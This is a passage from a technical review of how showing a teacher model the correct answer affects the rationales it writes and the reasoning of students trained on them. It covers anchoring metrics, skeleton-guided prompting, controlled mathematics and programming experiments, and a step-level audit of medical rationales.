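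Seeing the answer changes the teacher's predictions but does not always improve them. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the teacher's predictions shifted steadily as its prompt grew from the answer alone to a full solution with reasoning, but a larger shift did not make the training signal more useful. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) examined about 150 points where a model's reasoning had gone wrong and let either the student or a teacher that had seen the solution choose the next step. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher's choices raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, they did not help, and the rate went from 80.5% to 79.3%.

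Seeing the answer may also affect only a few parts of the rationale. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, hidden information distorts the teacher's predictions on only a small fraction of tokens. In the lighthouse rationale, these would include the year and perhaps the tokens that determine which document the teacher discusses first.

### Measuring dependence on the answer

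Peng and colleagues used three measures of anchoring, their term for how strongly a rationale depends on the answer, because tone is a poor guide to it.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's wording that reappears in the rationale:

> lexical anchoring = LCS(*R*, *A*) / |*A*|

LCS is the length of the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, and |*A*| is the number of tokens in the answer. The final results exclude overlap that comes from the question.

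Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in uncertainty about the rationale's next token when the answer is visible:

> trajectory anchoring = (1/|*R*|) Σₜ [*H*(*r*ₜ | *Q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁) − *H*(*r*ₜ | *Q*, *A*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁)]

*H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. To save computing time, Peng and colleagues measured the drop at only five points, after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the rationale.

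Suppose the text at the halfway point reads "The lighthouse got its first electric lamp in". Without the answer, a model gives 1924 a probability of 1/2 and 1919 and 1871 1/4 each, an entropy of 1.5 bits. With the answer, it gives 1924 a probability of 0.9 and 1919 0.1, which lowers the entropy to about 0.47 bits, a drop of 1.03 bits. If the drops at the other four points are 0.10, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02, trajectory anchoring is the average drop, 1.50 / 5 = 0.30 bits. This quantity is close to the loss in Hossain and colleagues' proof, but is estimated from a real model's predictions instead of an ideal student's.

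Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and measures how far the rationale makes the answer predictable:

> probabilistic anchoring = [log₂ *P*(*A* | *Q*, *R*) − log₂ *P*(*A* | *Q*)] / [−log₂ *P*(*A* | *Q*)]

The score is limited to between 0 and 1. If a model gives the answer, 1924, a probability of 1/8 before reading the rationale, the answer carries 3 bits of surprise. If the probability rises to 1/2 after reading it, 1 bit remains, so the rationale has removed two thirds of the surprise and scores 0.67.

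Sound reasoning makes its conclusion predictable, so a high score is not in itself a fault. The answer-blind rationale for the lighthouse, which rejects 1919 and cites Document 1, would also score high. The measure suits tasks with many acceptable responses, where a rationale that points to one exact response was probably written from it. It is much less informative for a question with one correct date.

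Peng and colleagues did use open-ended tasks. They took requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a large model, Qwen3-Max, draft a response to each and repeatedly improve it. They used the whole response as the "answer" and retrieved no documents. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote the rationales.

To calibrate the measures, they scored four reference texts: ordinary reasoning written without the response, the same kind of reasoning with the response added at the end, the response with its content words removed, and the response itself in place of any reasoning. They then sorted rationales into four zones:

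| Zone | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Low | Low |
| Encode | Low | High |
| Monitor | High | Low |
| Copy | High | High |

Trajectory anchoring averaged 0.023 for the ordinary reasoning and 0.315 for rationales written from the response under a neutral prompt. Some of this large difference could reflect style, since the neutral prompt was a request to explain a solution and the ordinary reasoning was written without one. Hossain and colleagues found that the content of the reference solution accounted for only 29.6% of the gap between teacher and student in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and that the rest came from the prompt's format and instructions.

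The next table rescales the scores so that ordinary reasoning is near 0 and the median of the four prompts is near 50.

| How the teacher wrote | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Share in the Reason zone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7 |
| Told to hide it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1 |
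| Skeleton method | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8 |

The shares are useful mainly for comparing the prompts with each other. The boundary between low and high is the median of the four prompts compared, so a different set of prompts would have given different shares, and the 38.0% should not be read as the proportion of rationales that contain genuine reasoning. The zone names are also approximate. When Peng and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, the reference text meant to represent Encode scored 0.70 on trajectory anchoring, above the 0.5 boundary, which puts it in Copy.

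### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues also tested instructions to conceal the answer, like those in *Beyond the Answer* and MedReason. Their hiding prompt tells the teacher three times not to reveal or hint at the solution in its explanation. A harsher version adds that any leak will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler".

Both versions lowered word overlap a little and raised trajectory anchoring. A teacher can follow the instruction by rewording, which reduces overlap without making the rationale depend less on the answer. For example, "The lighthouse changed over five years after electricity came to the town" does not contain "1924", but the writer needed the date to produce the sentence, and anyone with Document 3 can work out the date.

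To explain why trajectory anchoring rose, Peng and colleagues borrow the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes. People who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for it. A model told to avoid the answer might likewise keep the answer active while it writes. Peng and colleagues list what this analogy predicts, including more attention to the answer during writing, but leave the tests to future work. A simpler possible explanation is that the answer determines which words the teacher must avoid, so seeing it narrows the choice of the next word.

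The rise is small and inconsistent, so it may not need much explaining. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring went from 49.6 to 50.8 under the hiding prompt, while the share of rationales in the Reason zone rose from 37.6% to 38.9%. Two language models also disagreed when they judged 500 examples. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the hidden-answer rationales slightly more driven by the answer than the neutral ones, and GPT-5.4 rated them slightly less.

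An earlier version of the study made a stronger claim, based on a measure of how uncertainty rises and falls over a rationale. Peng and colleagues later replaced the measure because they found that it was sensitive to text length and that the claimed increase did not hold against a cleaner baseline. The abstract on the conference's website still describes the old measure. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that telling a teacher to hide the answer makes the text look more independent of the answer than it is.

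### Planning the steps first

Peng and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call structural skeleton-guided reasoning. The teacher first writes a skeleton, a numbered plan in which each line has one of eight labels (plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarise, branch, reflect or backtrack) and a short description of the step. The description must name an operation and not its result, so "calculate the ratio" is allowed and "calculate 0.5" is not. The teacher then writes the rationale, one paragraph per line of the plan. For the lighthouse, a skeleton might look like this:

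> 1. Plan: identify the event the question asks about.
> 2. Retrieve: find every mention of electric light in the documents.
> 3. Branch: compare the possible dates.
> 4. Evaluate: check whether each date refers to the lighthouse.
> 5. Summarise: state the date that passes the check.

A rationale that follows this plan has to discuss 1919, which the answer-conditioned lighthouse rationale never did.

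The teacher still sees the answer in both stages. In formal terms, it draws the skeleton *S* from *P*(*S* | *Q*, *A*) and the rationale from *P*(*R* | *S*, *Q*, *A*). Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much information about the answer can pass through a skeleton of *n* steps:

> *I*(*A*; *S* | *Q*) ≤ *n* log₂ 8 + Σᵢ *ε*ᵢ

Here *I* is mutual information for a fixed number of steps, and *ε*ᵢ is the most information that the description of step *i* reveals. With eight possible labels, each label can carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the labels of a ten-step skeleton can carry up to 30 bits. That is little compared with the information in a response of several paragraphs. But ten bits are enough to identify one year in a thousand, so the limit does not prevent the skeleton from revealing a short factual answer like 1924. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also does not cover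 the second stage, where the answer can influence the rationale directly.

The case for the method therefore rests on its measured results. It had the lowest score on all three kinds of anchoring, and 54.8% of its rationales fell in the Reason zone (50.6% with Qwen3-8B). Both judge models also rated its rationales as easier to follow without the response and less driven by the response. In one example about football fans, the neutral rationale includes the statement that its thinking "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response", while the skeleton version draws on the earlier conversation.

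### What students gained from less dependent rationales

Peng and colleagues next trained students on rationales for 100,000 LMArena requests. They also tested a variant of the skeleton method in which they first fine-tuned the teacher to write skeletons well. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Rationales in the training set | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
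| None (untrained model) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Told to hide it, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton method | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton method, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

ArenaHard has difficult chat requests, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps following instructions over a long conversation. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems.

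The skeleton students did best on all four. Making the plan before the rationale seems to matter most. When the teacher mixed planning with writing, the best student's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2. The hiding prompts led to better scores than the neutral prompt on ArenaHard but worse ones on MultiChallenge. If trajectory anchoring alone decided how useful a rationale is for training, their scores would have been worse on both.

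The fall on AIME from 70.0 to 33.3 cannot show that answer-conditioned rationales teach a harmful style of reasoning, although Peng and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. The comparison is with a model that had no further training, and the training data, as they point out, contained no mathematics comparable to competition problems. Fine-tuning on chat requests could have damaged the model's mathematics regardless of who wrote the rationales or how. The study lacks a control student trained on answer-blind rationales for the same requests. Lee and colleagues included that control in their own mathematics experiment and did find a penalty for answer-conditioned rationales.

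Peng and colleagues made a fairer comparison on ArenaHard, with 16,000 requests. Some students learned from forward reasoning, which the teacher wrote without seeing a response, and others learned from reasoning written backward from a response. They used two teachers, and each also judged its own students' responses.

| Rationales in the training set | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
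| Forward reasoning, one attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Forward reasoning, best of three attempts | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Backward, neutral prompt | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Backward, told to hide the answer | 45.5 | 36.9 |
| Backward, skeleton method | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Backward, skeleton method, fine-tuned teacher | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Under a neutral prompt, working backward lowered scores by 1.2 points with one teacher and 2.4 with the other, much less than the 37 points lost on AIME. The plain skeleton method more than made up for these losses, although with Kimi 2.5 it beat the best of three forward attempts by only 0.4 points. The gains were larger with the fine-tuned teacher, but it had learned from extra examples based on Qwen3-Max's reasoning, so part of its lead may come from better teaching material rather than weaker anchoring.

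### When the supplied answer is wrong

*One Student, Many Teachers* tested putting random wrong answers in the teacher's prompt and found that they made more than a little difference. They should make little difference if the teacher works out its conclusion from the question. The test used multiple-choice questions, and the teacher was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training.

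| Subject | Questions | Ended on the supplied wrong answer (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 44 | 59.1 | 13.3 |
| Biology | 40 | 62.5 | 14.0 |

The chance level allows for ordinary mistakes. A teacher with accuracy *a* on questions with *C* options is wrong 1 − *a* of the time, and if its mistakes are spread evenly, it lands on any particular wrong option (1 − *a*)/(*C* − 1) of the time. For comparison, the study tested a teacher that had learned the task through a trained prefix and had no answer in its prompt. It ended on the chosen wrong option 15.9% of the time in science and 12.5% in biology, close to the chance level.

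With samples this small, the rates could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction, which is far too little to close the gap. In one case, the correct option was C but the prompt supplied A. The teacher argued that A was correct and that the other options were therefore wrong.

A larger teacher might resist more often, especially if it is prompted to report discrepancies, as in MedReason. The test also left out mathematics, where the study's reasoning suggests the problem should be worst, because a bare numerical answer gives the teacher no steps to follow.

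A correctness filter makes errors of this kind worse because it checks rationales against the same faulty key. If the key gives 1919 for the lighthouse, the filter keeps every rationale that supports 1919 and discards any in which the teacher still answered 1924. An answer-blind teacher that reasons well would reach 1924 and fail the check, so the training set would lose the question but not gain a false explanation.

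## Does the student reason worse after training on such rationales?

In mathematics and programming, students trained on answer-conditioned rationales reason worse than students trained on answer-blind rationales for the same problems. Lee and colleagues report a 16-point loss on a standard mathematics test. Earlier studies had suggested the opposite, which probably helped answer-conditioning spread.

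### The early case for showing the answer

In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), one model is both teacher and student. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question, and a correctness filter keeps the rationales that end in the right answer. The model then retries the questions it failed, with the correct answer marked in its prompt. The researchers add the successful retries to the training set without the hint, fine-tune the original GPT-J on the combined set, and use the resulting model in the next round.

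| Benchmark | Bare answers (%) | STaR, answer-blind rationales only (%) | STaR, with answers shown after failure (%) | Training questions explained from the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.5 |

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, showing GPT-J the correct answer after it failed a question raised accuracy by 3.7 points. It also raised the share of training questions with a usable rationale from 69.7% to 86.7%. The extra questions could explain the gain, whatever the quality of the rationales. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only about 37 of the 7,473 training problems had a rationale written from the answer, too few to help or harm the model much. GPT-J could apparently seldom write a calculation that reached the answer, even when the answer was in its prompt.

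The clearest benefit was in adding long numbers digit by digit. One round of training with answers shown raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once instead of one length at a time. In this task a wrong step nearly always produces a wrong total, so the correctness filter removes most bad rationales.

As an alternative, Zelikman and colleagues also tried making the model's attempts more random so that some might succeed. The model then reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning more often, and the resulting models were worse. They recognised the train-test mismatch in rationales written from the answer, but left open the question of when such rationales help.

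*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) recommends always showing the teacher the answer. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, wrote reasoning for GSM8K problems and reached the correct answer on 59.98% of them unaided and 79.37% when shown the answer. In a sample the researchers examined, most of the benefit came from adding a missing step or correcting a wrong one, rather than from copying the answer onto the same faulty reasoning. They did not compare students trained on reasoning written with and without the answer.

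In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) left out the STaR step in which a model writes rationales from known answers because, in preliminary experiments, it had led to many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. They published no figures for this result.

*Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the first direct comparison of students, found almost no difference. GPT-3 wrote three sets of explanations. For the first, it worked without being given the answers, and the researchers discarded explanations that ended in a wrong answer. For the second, it explained the correct answer to every question, with no filter. The third set combined explanations from the first method where GPT-3 had succeeded with explanations from the second where it had failed. The students, small T5 models, learned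 to answer directly and, as a separate task, to write explanations. Li and colleagues tried three versions of the explanation task, and the table gives the average over all three.

| Explanations in the training set | CommonsenseQA (%) | StrategyQA (%) | OpenbookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 58.6 | 58.1 |
| Unaided, correct only | 63.9 | 60.3 | 59.6 |
| Written from the answer | 63.9 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
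| Mixture | 64.1 | 60.6 | 59.7 |

Li and colleagues favour the mixture because it produced the best single result on two of the three benchmarks, CommonsenseQA (64.50%) and StrategyQA (61.05%). The unaided set produced the best result on OpenbookQA (60.68%). All three sets helped by a point or two on average, so the averages give little reason to prefer one.

This experiment was unlikely to detect damage to reasoning, because the students answered the test questions directly, without writing an explanation first. The benchmarks also included no mathematics. As evidence of explainability, Li and colleagues had people compare explanations from a larger T5 student with GPT-3's on 100 questions that both models had answered correctly. The judges preferred GPT-3's explanation in 42% of cases and the student's in 14%, and the rest were ties. The judges could see the correct answer, so their ratings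 measure how plausible the explanations were.

### A controlled test in mathematics

The early studies had a confound, because showing the teacher the answer changes both how it writes and which questions reach the training set. Lee and colleagues removed this confound by using the same questions in both training sets. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote two chains of thought per problem with the answer hidden, and two more after being shown the answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. For each problem with a correct chain of both kinds, the researchers kept the first of each, which left 935 matched pairs. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with identical settings, and repeated the main comparison with three random seeds (the starting values that make each training run slightly different).

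| Test | Answer-blind student (%) | Answer-conditioned student (%) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| – easiest level | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| – middle level | 98.4 | 83.5 | 14.9 |
| – hardest level | 89.8 | 70.9 | 18.9 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad qualifiers) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

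(Lee and colleagues calculated the penalties before rounding, so some differ by 0.1 from the scores shown here and below.)

The penalty on MATH-500 was almost the same with every seed, at 15.6, 16.6 and 16.4 points. AIME scores are less precise because the test has only 60 problems, but the penalty there was at least 26.7 points each time. The harm generally grows with difficulty. It is absent on the easiest problems, perhaps because they need so little working that a student can solve them despite poor reasoning habits.

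Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so the answer-blind chains did not detectably improve its performance on the test, and the answer-conditioned chains damaged a skill it already had. The teacher could solve every problem in the set unaided, so the experiment measures the harm from showing it the answer but not the main benefit, which is being able to add harder problems.

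Chain length does not explain the result. The answer-conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and kept the correct answer. Another student trained on these shortened chains scored 95.0%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar loss with a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They trained it either on 800 correct responses it had written unaided or on 800 it had written while shown a full worked solution. Its score on MATH-500 was 92.2% before training, 90.9% after training on the unaided responses, and 65.5% after training on the guided ones. On AIME 2024, the corresponding scores were 54.8%, 51.0%, and 20.2%.

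Their guided responses were about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, and they did not control for length. The control that Lee and colleagues used does not settle whether length matters when the difference is so extreme. Kim and colleagues blame the loss of uncertainty words, because such words can lead a model to change its approach. To test this, they penalised these words during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good responses. The model's responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though accuracy fell less than it did in training with a teacher that had seen the solution.

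### What goes wrong in the student

Lee and colleagues trace the harm to where the answer appears in the chain. It appeared within the first fifth nearly twice as often in the answer-conditioned training chains as in the answer-blind ones. The students showed the same pattern on new problems, even though their prompts contained no answer. The answer-conditioned student stated its final answer early in 48.7% of its responses, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student and 38.7% for the untrained model. The gap between the two students is still about 10 points on problems that both solved.

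This evidence that the student inherited a habit is weaker than the evidence that it lost accuracy. The answer-conditioned student writes longer responses, so the first fifth of a response has more room for an answer. When Lee and colleagues instead counted answers within a fixed number of characters, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

The answer-conditioned student's longer responses are another sign of worse reasoning. It learned from shorter chains than the answer-blind student but wrote about 29% more in the test. On 7.4% of problems it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens or otherwise gave no usable answer, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had never learned to work out an unknown answer, so it kept writing without settling on one. On problems where both students gave an answer, the answer-conditioned student was still 9.5 points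 less accurate. According to the published counts for one training run, it solved 78 fewer of the 500 problems. Roughly 44 of these were due to wrong answers and 34 to missing ones.

To test whether the chains with early answers cause the harm, Lee and colleagues divided the answer-conditioned set in two. In 438 chains the answer appeared within the first fifth, and in the other 497 it came later or not at all. They trained a student on each part. The two parts contain different problems, however, and a problem with an early answer may simply be an easy one that teaches little. They therefore also trained students on the answer-blind chains for the same two groups of problems. These are the MATH-500 scores for one seed:

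| Training chains | Problems in the "early" group (%) | Problems in the "late" group (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-conditioned | 64.2 | 86.2 | 22.0 |
| Answer-blind | 94.0 | 94.8 | 0.8 |

The second row shows how much the choice of problems matters by itself, and subtracting it from the first leaves the effect of the chains. This calculation is called a difference-in-differences:

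> (86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 22.0 − 0.8 = 21.2 points

The mean over three seeds was 16.9 points. The chains with early answers therefore cause most of the harm, though the student trained on the late group still scored 8.6 points below its answer-blind counterpart.

The researchers then deleted the line where the answer first appeared from each of the 438 harmful chains. The median cut was 302 characters, about 1.4% of a chain. Training on the edited chains instead of the originals raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%, closing 83% of the gap to the answer-blind student. Lee and colleagues conclude that stating the answer early causes most of the harm.

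Stating the answer early is not always harmful, however. Nearly half (48.9%) of the answer-blind chains for the same problems also do this, and the student trained on them scored 94.0%. An answer-blind teacher that states the answer early has presumably found it by a quick calculation, which a student can learn to do. An answer-conditioned teacher can instead copy the answer from its prompt, with nothing earlier in the text leading to it, so a student that imitates this has to guess.

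### Other tasks, students and teachers

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in programming, where the known answer is a reference solution and the filter keeps only reasoning whose final program passes the tests. They also tried a smaller student and teachers from other model families.

| Comparison | Answer-blind (%) | Answer-conditioned (%) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, MBPP+ | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
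| Programming, HumanEval+ | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B taught by Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 78.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B taught by Nemotron-8B | 94.0 | 79.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B taught by GLM-Z1-9B | 93.0 | 82.8 | 10.2 |

The last three rows are MATH-500 scores. In programming, the penalty on MBPP+ was positive with all three seeds, and shortening the answer-blind chains again made no difference. The HumanEval+ result is less certain, only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Copying part of the reference solution word for word is much like announcing the answer in mathematics. Within the first fifth of the reasoning, 13.0% of the answer-conditioned chains contained such copying, compared with 1.3% of the answer-blind ones.

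The result for the smaller student, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, is the least reliable. Its penalties with the three seeds were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points, so the average of 6.9 could easily be due to chance. This uncertainty matters because distillation usually means training a small student on a larger teacher's text. Small students may still be harmed, since the penalty was 29.8 points in a single run where the same model learned from chains it had written itself.

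That run is part of a wider comparison of eight reasoning models, each trained on its own chains. The second column below shows how much more often the model answered early when it could see the answer.

| Model | Increase in early answers (points) | Before training (%) | Answer-blind (%) | Answer-conditioned (%) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
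| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

Models with a larger increase in early answers when they see the answer also have larger penalties, with a correlation of 0.96. Researchers can therefore screen a teacher using a small sample of chains and no training. This measure is cruder than the three kinds of anchoring that Peng and colleagues defined, but Lee and colleagues used it to predict a penalty of 17.4 points for Nemotron-8B before training it, and the actual penalty was 17.6. The correlation is based on only eight models, and six of the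 eight penalties come from single runs. Lee and colleagues excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had by far the largest increase in early answers, because both of its students collapsed to below 5% accuracy.

Answer-conditioned training appears to help DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.4%. A study without an answer-blind control would have reported this as a success and missed the 7.3 points that the student could also have gained. Even the gain is doubtful, because Kim and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 92.2% on the same benchmark. Lee and colleagues' test settings may have lowered the untrained model's score, and training may have partly offset that effect.

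### Asking for a derivation instead of a justification

An answer-conditioned prompt contains the answer and an instruction to reach it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer and changing only the instruction.

| Instruction to the teacher | Student's MATH-500 score (%) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive from scratch and give the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
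| Neutral instruction, "final-check" | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction, "out-of-band" | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the harm comes from the request to justify the answer. The answer's visibility alone lowers the score by about one point, though the true drop may be nearer two. Lee and colleagues trained the two neutral students with slightly different memory settings, and an answer-blind student trained with those settings scored 96.2% in its one run.

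These results suggest that instructions to conceal the answer achieved so little for Peng and colleagues because a teacher can hide an answer and still write towards it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer changes the task and removes nearly three quarters of the penalty without using more resources. But the experiment used mathematics problems, and the teacher could solve all of them unaided. It does not show what a teacher would do if told to derive an answer it cannot derive.

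STaR shows the model the answer so that it can also train on problems it failed to solve. Lee and colleagues imitated this approach with Qwen3-8B. They combined answer-blind chains for problems it had solved with chains written from the answer for problems it had failed, and the latter made up 45.8% of the set. A student trained on the combined set scored 91.2%, while one trained on the answer-blind chains alone scored 95.2%. If the harm were proportional to the share of answer-conditioned chains, the drop would have been about 7 points instead of 4.0, so the new problems may have taught the student something, but not enough to make up for the way their solutions were written. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the added chains made up 27.6% of the set, the score was 1.5 points lower than with answer-blind chains alone.

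The original STaR results are consistent with this. Only about a tenth of STaR's training rationales on CommonsenseQA came from shown answers, and GPT-J could hardly reason before this training. Training on more questions could therefore help it a lot, and there was little good reasoning to damage. For a model that already reasons well, it is safer to generate rationales without showing the answer and leave out the problems that cannot be solved this way. Another option, which takes more compute, is to train the teacher with a reward for rationales that help a student.

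### Where the penalty may not apply

Lee and colleagues found no penalty on two multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, the answer-conditioned student scored 54.0% and the answer-blind student 54.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer-conditioned student scored higher, at 40.2% compared with 37.6%. They argue that choosing an option requires little derivation, so the training has little to damage.

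That explanation fits GPQA-Diamond poorly, since its graduate-level science questions often need several steps of reasoning. Lee and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3-8B at 41.9% on this benchmark. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a similar score, 39.3%, for the model when it answers without reasoning first, and 62.0% when it reasons. The students in the multiple-choice test may therefore also have answered mostly without long reasoning. If so, the test could not have detected damage to that reasoning, just as Li and colleagues' test could not. Peng and colleagues' students, trained on answer-conditioned rationales for chat requests, did score lower on GPQA-Diamond than the untrained model.

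Results in science also depend on whether the test resembles the training. Kim and colleagues note that self-distillation improves scores in chemistry and lowers them in mathematics. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, while the mathematics set covers thousands of varied problems and the test problems are new. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that self-distillation on chemistry questions raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered its average in four other areas by 16.6 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the chemistry score to 68.9% and the average in the other areas by 1.6 points. On new programming problems, self-distillation lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. These students did not train on finished rationales, so the figures do not apply directly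 to those that do, but they show that a narrow test can miss a broad loss.

Lee and colleagues used no retrieved documents in their experiments, and they limit their claims to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. There are three reasons to expect a smaller penalty in document-based question answering. First, when a document states the answer, the teacher can cite it and need not invent the steps, as it must in the mathematical case that *One Student, Many Teachers* predicts will be worst. In the lighthouse example, Document 1 supplies the only step that matters. Second, rationales about documents are usually a paragraph long, so a student is unlikely to run out of space before it answers, a failure that accounted for over 40% of the loss in the run described above. Third, the students in RAG projects are often ordinary chat models with no trained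 habit of long reasoning to damage.

The available evidence from RAG shows no clear harm, but it is hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues found that InstructRAG's student scored about one point higher when its teacher could see the answer. They did not filter the rationales, however, so the answer-blind teacher's student also trained on its teacher's mistakes. The benefit of more correct answers could have hidden any harm from worse reasoning. They also tested a PopQA-trained student on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and its score rose from 58.5% to 60.4%. That is only about three problems, but it gives no sign of the broad damage that occurred in mathematics.

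Some questions about documents are more like mathematics problems. They may require combining facts from several articles or choosing between two plausible dates, or the search may have missed the document with the answer. In these cases the teacher must either reason towards a conclusion or, if it already has the answer, invent reasoning that leads to it. In mathematics, the penalty was absent on the easiest problems and large on the hard ones. In RAG, it is therefore most likely to appear on questions like these, and an average over many simple look-ups could hide it.

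## Are the statements in the student's rationales true?

In medicine, distillation can make a student's answers more accurate but its rationales less accurate. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, checked one student's rationales step by step. Of the steps they could classify, 30.6% contained a factual error before training and 50.3% did afterward.

The teacher apparently had to find the answers itself, because the appendix describes a filter that kept only the training questions it had answered correctly. Access to the answers therefore cannot be the cause, and the result concerns training on rationales in general, including those written without seeing the answers.

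### How the audit worked

The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model. The teacher wrote chains of thought for the training questions of MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and the student learned to imitate them. Jiang and colleagues then collected one rationale for each of the 1,273 test questions from the untrained model, the trained student and the teacher.

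They split each rationale into steps at its numbered lines or paragraphs and gave the steps one at a time to a judge, the language model Kimi-K2.6. The judge saw the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step, so a persuasive overall argument could not influence it. Its prompt told it to ignore tone, hedging and confidence and to decide only whether the medical content was wrong. It labelled each step correct, error or uncertain, and the error rate leaves out the uncertain steps:

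> step error rate = errors / (errors + correct steps)

For the trained student this is 4,113 / (4,113 + 4,058) = 50.3%.

| | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question (%) | 72.9 | 76.3 | – |
| Accuracy, majority vote over 64 answers (%) | 74.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | – |
| Step error rate, all questions (%) | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
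| Step error rate, questions both versions answered correctly (%) | 22.1 | 37.5 | – |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so a lower value is better. The training worked by every measure that developers usually report.

The gain under majority voting overstates what a user would notice, because a user normally sees one answer, and the gain for a single answer is 3.4 points. Training corrected the majority vote on 159 questions and made it wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the correct option was already the untrained model's second choice. Training mostly changed the outcome of close votes, which can happen without the student learning much new medicine.

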